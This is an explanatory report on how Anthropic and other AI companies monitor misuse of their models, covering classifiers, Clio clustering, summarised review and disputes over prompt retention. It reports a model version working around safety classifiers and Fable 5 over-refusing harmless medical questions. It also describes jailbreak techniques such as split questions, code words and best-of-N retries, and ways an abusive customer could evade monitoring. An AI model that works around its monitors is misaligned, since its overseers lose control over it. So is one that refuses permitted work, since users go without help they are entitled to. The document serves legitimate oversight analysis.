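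Finally, changes in harmless traffic can raise the false-positive rate even when the attacks, the detector and the threshold stay the same. In a test on malware, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that a threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent produced 0.35 percent in one month and 0.62 percent in another, although a common measure of the detector's accuracy barely changed. On 2,000,000 requests, a rise from 0.1 to 0.35 percent would add about 5,000 false blocks. The paper recommends monitoring the alert rate. Labelling a random sample of blocks each month would then show whether a rise came from attackers or from harmless users.

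### Campaigns to copy Claude

Counting accounts does not show how many attackers there are when one organisation controls thousands of accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China.

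The figures average about 700 exchanges per account, so a single account may not have stood out. A single prompt would not have stood out either. Anthropic's example is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give fully reasoned insights. A jailbreak detector would have no reason to block that, so the trend in blocked requests would not have changed. The campaigns became visible because variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

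Anthropic linked the accounts largely through metadata, comparing network addresses, request details and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Request metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic checked the timing of the MiniMax campaign against that company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

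Resellers made the campaigns harder to trace. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Some traffic also came through cloud hosts. A company that removed addresses and payment details from its records to protect privacy would find it much harder to link these accounts.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but outsiders can't check those attributions because its post contains none of the underlying records. The post also contains no response from the three companies. China's Ministry of Commerce later rejected American accusations of distillation involving a model that Moonshot released in July 2026. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American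 companies distil Chinese models. It did not discuss Anthropic's account data.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that supported the accusation against all three companies and named three more. At least one detail in the advisory appears to be wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

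Anthropic's later counts are hard to read as a trend. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that operators linked to Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. ThePrint reported that by September Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July. These counts average about 640,000 and 1.6 million exchanges a day, respectively. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have found new links and reassigned old traffic. Anyone comparing such counts needs to know when the company did the analysis as well as when the traffic arrived.

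The same caution applies to a reported fall. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If some distillers have moved to accounts that Anthropic hasn't yet linked to them, the real reduction is smaller.

The American agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. They also want model companies, cloud hosts and resellers to compare activity, since each may see only part of a campaign. More controversially, they advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why, and could prove it only if the company had logged which answers it altered.

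## How Anthropic monitors use of Claude

Anthropic looks for misuse of Claude in three main ways. Classifiers check each exchange while Claude is still answering. A tool called Clio groups large numbers of conversations to find patterns across accounts. A method called hierarchical summarisation condenses one user's activity into a report for human reviewers. Classifiers alone would probably have missed the distillation campaigns, because each prompt looked harmless on its own.

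### Classifiers that act during the conversation

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the classifiers as Claude models that each look for a particular kind of violation. Several can run on the same conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can steer the answer by adding to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer. Anthropic also investigates patterns of violations and may warn the account holder or close the account.

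Customers may not notice steering. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards silently weakened some answers about AI development, and a customer's own log would have shown a weakened answer as an ordinary completed request. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, as quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). Anthropic apologised two days after the release, following protests from researchers, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). It also withdrew the policy.

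The best-documented classifiers are meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls them constitutional classifiers because it trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules for what to allow and block. In the early-2025 version, one classifier checked the prompt and another the answer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews such systems, reports that the pair cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

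*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that version. An attacker could split a forbidden question across several functions in code and ask Claude to reassemble it, so that the first classifier received only fragments. Or the attacker could ask Claude to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that did not have the prompt. These disguises make the model less capable. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2 percent to 49 percent in one case and 32.3 percent in the other.

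The newer system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges the answer together with the prompt, in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). At each token $t$, the probe multiplies the activations $\psi_t$ by learned weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b.$$

A higher score means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate small classifier needs about 8 billion.

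Training the probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score the answer while Claude is writing it. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those too. The researchers therefore average the score over 16 tokens and weight each position in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, where $\bar z_t$ is that average. Positions with low averages then have little effect on training, while a high average in a harmless exchange has a large effect.

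If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

In a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the next stage. It can flag that many because the system doesn't refuse any exchange until it has the combined score.

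### How often the classifiers refuse

The two-stage system uses 3.5 percent as much computing power as the older pair of classifiers. If the older pair increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent, the new system increases it by a little under 1 percent. That agrees with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1 percent, which *Exstill* cites.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without blocking any. The system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. Cunningham and colleagues counted refusals among all queries, including any real attacks, although *Exstill* describes the figure as a share of harmless queries. They don't report how many refusals would have been mistakes, so wrongful refusals would have made up at most 0.05 percent of traffic, and possibly much less.

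The comparison with the earlier 0.38 percent also overstates the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent. Most of the fall from 0.38 percent probably came from changes in thresholds and training, and little from the probe.

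To see what the system misses, Anthropic paid people to look for a single method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, meaning a method that worked on more than five of the questions. Attackers of the older system had found 13 in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times the rate. But because the new system's rate is based on one success, its true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the older system's 0.019.

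These figures don't apply to Fable 5, a more capable model with much broader classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through, and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured the effect from outside. They gave Fable 5 questions from eight medical test sets and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. On six of the sets, it refused between 8.0 and 99.4 percent of the questions. Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4 percent of the written exam questions, while Fable 5 refused 17.4 percent of one such set, MedQA. Its refusal rate was highest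 on a set that lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten likeliest rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, and rewording the request prevented refusal in only 104 of them.

Results from the same test seemed to conflict with Anthropic's description of its safeguards. According to Anthropic, when a request to Fable 5 is blocked, a less capable Claude model answers instead. For all 1,945 refusals, however, the application programming interface (API), through which customers' software calls Claude, listed Fable 5 as the responding model. Most of the refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues examined to check this were empty, although some contained clinical reasoning. The researchers concluded that the system had blocked the requests without rerouting them, but cautioned that the API's model field might not reliably show internal routing. If an operator had assumed that a fallback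 model would answer, one in six medical questions could have gone unanswered without the operator noticing.

Anthropic has since narrowed the biology classifier. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products. That figure comes from Anthropic's own tests, and finding the new refusal rate on the medical questions would still require running them again.

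Cybersecurity requests are hard to classify because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts them into four categories, from prohibited (such as tampering with logs) to benign (such as analysing logs). The benign category also includes taking malware apart to see how it works, but a later Anthropic help page warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. Security professionals can apply for a programme that reduces the blocking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. The card's executive summary gives no rates for either comparison.

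### Clio and patterns across accounts

A classifier is built to detect harms that its designers have already thought of. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool meant to reveal other harms. The tool takes a sample of conversations and extracts features from each, such as the language, the number of turns and a short summary of what the user wanted. It then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

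The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, often thousands, by putting each one in the group whose average is nearest. A language model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description. Clio then combines the groups into broader ones, so an analyst can start with a broad group such as "writing assistance" and work down to requests for a dark comedy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

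Analysts normally see only the descriptions of groups. The models in Clio are instructed to leave out private details. Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and uses a model to remove any description that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, details that could identify a person or small group appeared in about 10 percent of the original texts, about 1.5 percent of the summaries, and none of the final descriptions. A language model graded the texts, after scoring 98 percent on a separate accuracy test.

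The term "privacy-preserving" in the Clio paper's title applies to only some of Clio's uses. When Anthropic uses Clio to search for abuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts, which Anthropic needs to do to ban anyone.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94 percent to the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. This result probably overstates Clio's accuracy on real conversations, because Claude models both wrote and sorted the test conversations, and real users are seldom so clear about what they want. On a similar set about harmful or unethical subjects, accuracy was 84 percent. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both how it wrote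 these conversations and how it sorted them. They also read 200 real conversations and judged 96 percent of Clio's summaries accurate.

Clio helped Anthropic find and remove a coordinated network that was producing spam to attract search traffic. One large group of conversations contained requests from many different accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff discovered the network when they investigated the accounts. Clio compares meanings, whereas a search for identical text might have missed the network. The paper doesn't give the number of accounts or describe how staff established that one operation controlled them.

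Clio can miss a single conversation about something very dangerous, because one conversation may not form a group. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a kind of misuse isn't happening. They treat its groups as leads for people to investigate, and Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically based on these groups.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its other classifiers. A Claude model gave each of 500,000 conversations a concern score from 1 to 5, and Anthropic compared the average score in each group with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. Groups with many flags but low scores suggested false positives, and groups with few flags but high scores suggested that the classifiers had missed harmful conversations.

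Classifiers often flagged harmless conversations, including requests for help with CVs and job applications. The researchers suspect that the personal details in these requests made them look like attempts to track someone. A hiring assistant sends a model mostly CVs and job applications, so an operator that builds one on Claude has good reason to log refusals and check whether they affect some kinds of applicant more than others. The classifiers also flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters.

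Classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, although Anthropic's rules forbade it. They flagged only 31 percent of conversations in a group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed.

The comparison treats one Claude model's scores as correct. Those scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on 200 conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean that both ranked the conversations identically). But if the classifiers and the scoring model both missed the same kind of harm, the comparison would not reveal it.

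The published findings cover only free and Pro users of Claude's own chat service, not Team and Enterprise customers or API users. For safety investigations, Anthropic also ran Clio on some direct API traffic, but excluded certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. The hiring firm could therefore have been left out of the published study but still have appeared in a safety investigation.

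By August 2025, Anthropic was describing Clio as part of its regular monitoring. Real-time classifiers also cover business traffic, as Okonkwo and colleagues found when their API requests were refused. Unlike Clio, which needs stored conversations, classifiers can check a request without storing it. In 2026, a dispute arose over how long Anthropic may keep business customers' prompts.

### Hierarchical summarisation and the review queue

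In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Such an agent is hard to monitor one step at a time, because clicking a button on a website may be part of testing the site or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

When an agent opens a job advertisement, fills in the form and uploads a CV, it looks like someone applying for a job. If the same account does this 400 times in a day under 400 names, it is probably flooding employers with fake candidates, but a classifier might find nothing wrong with any single application.

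In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described Anthropic's approach in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A language model first writes a summary of a few hundred tokens for each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots. The summary covers what the user seemed to want and what happened in the real world as a result.

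A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report lists the kinds of use, analyses possible harms, assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions. In the example, the report could describe 400 applications under different names and cite a few.

The level of harm determines which reports go to human reviewers. A reviewer reads the report first and, if it seems to describe a violation, opens the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The random sample matters because the model might have cited only the few interactions that support a mistaken conclusion. If the reviewer confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

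The instructions define various harms, but the model must also flag obviously harmful behaviour that fits none of the definitions. The system did this at least once, when it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the instructions had not specifically covered. Apart from the activity of known testers, the worst behaviour Anthropic had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

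Members of Anthropic's safeguards team checked summaries of single interactions against the originals. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. If 4 percent are inaccurate, a report based on 200 interactions would include about eight inaccurate summaries. These errors matter little for a click farm, where the same behaviour appears throughout, but they matter more if only one of the 200 interactions was harmful and its summary left out the harm.

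The evidence that the reports themselves are reliable is weaker. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable and mention measuring precision and recall (the share of real violations that the system found), but their post contains neither figure. Recall would also be hard to measure with this method, because reviewers opened the prompts only when a report already suggested a violation, so they were unlikely to find violations that the reports had missed.

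An operator can make this review more precise by identifying its individual users to Anthropic. Anthropic advises API customers to assign each user an identifier and, if they choose, to pass it on in hashed form. If the hiring firm does this, Anthropic can tell it which hash was involved in misuse, and the firm can look up the recruiter in its own records. Otherwise, all the firm's recruiters look like a single customer to Anthropic, and one recruiter's misuse could put the whole firm's access at risk.

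The report is convenient for a reviewer, but it would be a poor substitute for the transcript in a later investigation. If Anthropic closed an account and then deleted the prompts, an investigator would have only a model's description of what the user did. To let anyone check the decision, Anthropic would have to keep the cited interactions, the random sample and the reviewer's reasons.

### Checking the company's account

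Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that Claude is safe and that its safeguards rarely bother honest customers. Outsiders can check the classifiers to some extent, because anyone with access can send prompts and count the refusals. Okonkwo and colleagues did this for harmless medical questions. Their results show that 0.05 percent would be a misleading estimate of Claude's overall refusal rate, but they don't measure how many dangerous requests get through.

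Amazon researchers provided evidence of the second kind in June 2026, when they found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the researchers' findings, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July.

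Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the method had reached only into the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the method in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also said that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. This outside opinion is useful, but it was made public by Anthropic, whose safeguards were being tested.

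Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a longer arrangement that gives CAISI and UK AISI access to Anthropic's systems during development. Testers with this access can find weaknesses that ordinary customers could not. Outsiders learn the most from this work when the testers publish the results themselves.

Anthropic publishes some unflattering findings. Cunningham and colleagues admit that experts outside their paid testing programme found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs. The Fable 5.1 system card also covers Mythos 5.1, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, and reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers in rare cases. These admissions make the rest of what Anthropic reports more believable, but some figures are still missing, such as how many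 accounts reviewers examine, how many they close and how many closures they later reverse.

Outsiders cannot test Clio or hierarchical summarisation by sending a few prompts, because users don't see the output of either. An independent auditor could create accounts that imitate click farms or spam networks, mix them with harmless ones, and count how many of each reach the review queue. That would measure misses and false alarms without showing the auditor real customers' conversations.

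### Screening at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have also described how they screen traffic. In 2025, OpenAI used a fast classifier to identify conversations about biology and a second classifier, which took more compute, to examine them. Anthropic's first stage screens for attempted jailbreaks instead. OpenAI's approach would send a student's biology homework to the second stage, but its first classifier does not have to recognise an attack.

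The companies' monitoring methods are becoming more alike. Google DeepMind uses probes on the activations of its Gemini models to catch attempted cyberattacks, according to *Exstill*. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) cites a November 2026 research post by OpenAI on training classifiers that use activations.

The companies use similar methods, but their refusal rates aren't comparable because each company has different users and blocks different things. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds so that each classifier flagged 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations that Piet and colleagues also used. If all three companies reported what share of WildChat their live systems flag, outsiders could at least compare the systems on the same conversations.

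## The 2026 dispute over retaining business customers' prompts

Clio and hierarchical summarisation compare many conversations, so someone has to store those conversations. Anthropic had agreed not to keep those of some business customers. In June 2026 it stopped offering those terms for its most capable models, and banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built systems that can leave the prompts with the customer and let monitoring software search them there.

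### What zero data retention leaves behind

Under zero data retention, Anthropic does not store customers' prompts and answers, except to comply with the law or combat misuse, but it keeps the results from its safety classifiers. If a recruiter's request sets off a classifier, Anthropic has a flag on the hiring firm's account but usually not the prompt or answer.

ZDR also does not cover every function. If the hiring firm has ZDR at OpenAI but submits a thousand CVs as an overnight batch, OpenAI may keep the data until someone deletes it, because it excludes its batch function from ZDR. Even where ZDR applies, OpenAI may cache encrypted numbers computed from a prompt for up to 24 hours.

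### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts to and answers from its "covered models" for 30 days. It considers these models substantially more capable, and more dangerous if misused. In June there were two, Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six. The rule affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), including those that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. It didn't affect people using Claude's consumer apps, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

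A customer that buys directly from Anthropic can turn on retention for one workspace, a separate area within its account, and keep ZDR in the others. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says that requests to a covered model from a workspace without retention return an error. The hiring firm could therefore use Fable 5 to write its own software in a workspace with retention and send CVs to an older model from a workspace with ZDR.

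Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it longer. By default, no employee can read the data. When the systems flag a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it. Anthropic logs each access and says reviewers cannot alter the log.

On 12 June, AWS withdrew both models from Amazon Bedrock at Anthropic's request because of the American export controls. Some teams had already turned on data sharing to get Fable 5, so they were left with a looser privacy setting but no access to the model. InfoQ (2026) advised them to change the setting back. Under its later terms, AWS keeps Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic itself for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review whatever a classifier flags.

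### The argument for keeping prompts

Anthropic's main argument is that some attacks become visible only across many requests, so a system that checks each request and discards it will miss them. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes small changes to the same prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model answers. If each variation independently has a chance $p$ of getting through, the chance that at least one of $n$ does is

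$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a filter stops 99.5 percent of variations, $p$ is 0.005, and an attacker who tries 400 of them has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one through.

This example doesn't fully support the argument. The filter would block about 398 of the 400 attempts, and Anthropic keeps classifier results even under ZDR. Anthropic should easily notice nearly 400 flags on one account in an afternoon, even without the prompts.

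Stored text matters more when no single request looks suspicious. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described such a case to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Stolen credentials pose a similar problem, because a thief with a bank's access key can send requests that look like the bank's own. Network addresses would identify some thieves, but not one working from inside the bank's systems.

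Anthropic could summarise each exchange immediately and store the summary instead of the prompts. But a useful summary of a lawyer's question about a secret merger would probably mention the merger, and later searches would miss anything the summary had left out.

The argument doesn't show that 30 days is the right period. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic says only that it needs the data for "a meaningful period of time". An attacker who sent one question every 11 days would never have more than three in any 30-day window. A plan of 12 questions would then take four months, so the window would still slow a patient attacker. It would work better against best-of-N attacks, which need hundreds of attempts.

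Anthropic hasn't said how many attacks it caught only because it had stored the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much the stored data improved detection. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company expected the policy to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Its willingness to accept those risks suggests that it believed its own argument.

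### What the customers objected to

Many of the objections were about who holds the data. If a bank lets Anthropic hold its prompts, Anthropic becomes another supplier with access to sensitive data. The bank then has to notify its own customers, update contracts, and meet internal rules on how suppliers store and audit that data. Anthropic reported these complaints, among others, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

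Customers also objected to Anthropic's staff reading flagged conversations. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged material, such as confidential client communications that the other side in a lawsuit normally cannot demand to see. If an outsider reads this material, an opponent may argue that the client has lost that protection. Drug companies and banks have their own rules about who may see safety reports or non-public financial information, and they already have staff cleared to see them. According to Help Net Security, these firms were willing to have flagged material reviewed but wanted to choose the reviewer.

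The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to have a supplier store personal data under a suitable contract, although the company has to justify and limit the storage. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is therefore too sweeping when it says that storing such data violates the GDPR. American health law doesn't rule out retention either. OpenAI lets customers who have signed its healthcare addendum process patient data through eligible functions even when OpenAI retains it. For many firms, the obstacle was probably their existing promises to clients, which take time to renegotiate.

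### OpenAI's and Anthropic's alternatives

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some risks can be seen only across several interactions, but proposed to look for them without its staff reading the content. The content can stay on infrastructure the customer controls, which OpenAI counts as zero data retention, or be stored on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.

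Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, and eight members of a group representing large American banks had spent months on it, although the timing makes the announcement look like a reply to OpenAI. The system analyses a rolling window of stored traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. Customers can choose separately whether to hold the data, whether to hold the encryption keys, and whether to have only automated review. The table shows the arrangement for customers who choose all three.

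| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who stores the text** | Anthropic, or AWS or Google on their own platforms | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer or OpenAI |
| **Who holds the keys** | The company storing the text, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer, according to the August preview |
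| **What the software reads** | Prompts and answers from the past 30 days | Prompts and answers in a window of undisclosed length | Prompts and answers across related interactions |
| **Who reviews a flag** | Approved Anthropic reviewers, or AWS staff on Bedrock | The customer's security team | The customer; OpenAI's staff see no content |
| **What the model company's staff learn** | The flagged conversation, if Anthropic reviews it | What the customer reports back | The category and severity of the alert |
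| **Exceptions** | Longer storage for flagged data or legal reasons | No separate list in the announcement | OpenAI keeps and reviews images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |

American law requires model companies to report apparent child abuse images, so OpenAI makes an exception to ZDR and keeps flagged images for manual review. Anthropic didn't discuss such images in its September announcement, but it is subject to the same law.

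Under both new systems, a copy of the customer's prompts still exists. "Zero retention" means that the model company's staff cannot read the copy, or that the company does not hold it. A law firm that chose ZDR because it wanted nobody to keep its prompts would now have to keep them itself, and a thief or a court could then try to get them.

Customer-held keys also offer less protection than they may seem, because the monitoring software must be able to decrypt the prompts to read them. The customer relies on that software to send out only what the company has promised. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses technical ways to support such promises. One is confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a machine that even the machine's operator can't inspect. Another is remote attestation, which lets an outsider check which software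 is running there. Tetali lists software updates among the remaining difficulties. An update can change what the monitor does with the data, so a check of an earlier version provides little evidence of what the current one does.

### What moves to the customer

A customer that keeps its own logs also has to set the access rules and manage the encryption keys. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but the cloud host bills the customer for storing the data, reading and writing it, and moving it out of the host's network.

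The bill may be small. Suppose a bank sends 10 million requests a month, each with 40 kilobytes of text, for a total of 400 gigabytes. At an assumed price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte, storing it costs $10 a month. If the monitoring software copies all 400 gigabytes out of the host's network every day at 9 cents per gigabyte, that adds $1,080 a month.

Handling the alerts could cost more. When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which the customer can collect from its cloud storage or feed into the software its security team uses for other alerts. If one request in 100,000 led to a Safety Case, the bank would get 100 a month. If each took an hour to review, they would take up well over half of one analyst's time. A large bank has a team to review them, but the hiring firm may not.

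According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the cases contain no prompts or answers. This reduces the harm if a case leaks, but an analyst has to open the stored transcripts to find out what happened.

The same storage could help with legal record-keeping. The EU AI Act generally requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for six months, much longer than a 30-day window, but a customer that controls the storage can keep a copy for longer.

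### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when the culprit is an employee, a thief with stolen credentials, or an agent that has exceeded its instructions, but it works badly when the customer is the attacker. If a small company used Claude to run extortion campaigns, its own security team would receive the Safety Case. The company could ignore the warning and also learn from it which behaviour triggers an alert.

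Anthropic's announcement quotes a customer who praises the system for giving it "control of what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected". That control is an advantage for a bank investigating a rogue employee, but a dishonest customer would value it too.

OpenAI has the clearer answer. It receives its own signal giving the type and severity of the suspected activity, and can use it to decide whether to act against the customer. It can therefore suspend an account without the customer's cooperation, but it would have to do so without reading the conversations. A customer that appeals can choose to share them, so one that had misused the model could share only the harmless parts. A law firm suspended by mistake might have to disclose privileged material to get its access back.

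OpenAI has a stronger measure called Safety Retention. When reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a specific customer for particular models, then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag. It has to notify the customer in writing first, so an attacker would know when to stop. Withdrawing ZDR also can't recover prompts that OpenAI never kept.

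Anthropic relies more on the customer, whose security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). Anthropic hasn't explained in its announcement what it would do if the team lied or never replied. It has some other protection, because only eligible organisations can join and its classifiers still check each request as it arrives. For customers using ZDR while they wait for the new system, Anthropic also reserves the right to withdraw it in response to misuse.

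A customer that holds the only copy of a transcript could delete or edit it before an investigator asks for it. If the model company kept a hash of each transcript, an investigator could at least detect an edit.

Campaigns spread over several customers are even harder to detect. The distillers that Anthropic accused in February used about 24,000 accounts, and Anthropic found them by comparing those accounts. Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud host operates Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and all the data stays within the host's environment. An attacker who split a campaign between the two platforms would leave part of the evidence with each host, so the hosts would need some way to compare alerts.

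### What was in use by December 2026

Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. It works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and Anthropic says support for Microsoft's platform is coming soon.

OpenAI had promised to start rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. By late November, it had published the paper and was referring customers to an appendix of it and to a setup guide. Approved customers could configure the system by then, according to OpenAI's documentation, so the company had moved beyond the early tests it described in August. The documentation doesn't give the number of customers using the system. Neither company's system covers consumer accounts.

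The same documentation weakens the contrast OpenAI drew with Anthropic in August. OpenAI now reserves the right to deny specific customers ZDR for a model and to keep their content on its own servers, in encrypted logs that its staff will not read unless the law requires it. OpenAI calls this Private Retention. Anthropic applies its retention rule to every customer of a covered model unless it grants an exception, whereas OpenAI offers ZDR to approved customers but can withdraw it.

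Anthropic has only made exceptions to its requirement, although CX Today's headline says it dropped the requirement. In early December, a ZDR customer without special permission still had to switch on 30-day retention to use Fable 5.1. Since September, eligible customers have been able to use Fable models under ZDR for their own internal applications while they wait for the new system. The hiring firm sells its assistant to employers, so it may not qualify, although Anthropic lets the makers of some products built on Claude offer the option to their business customers.

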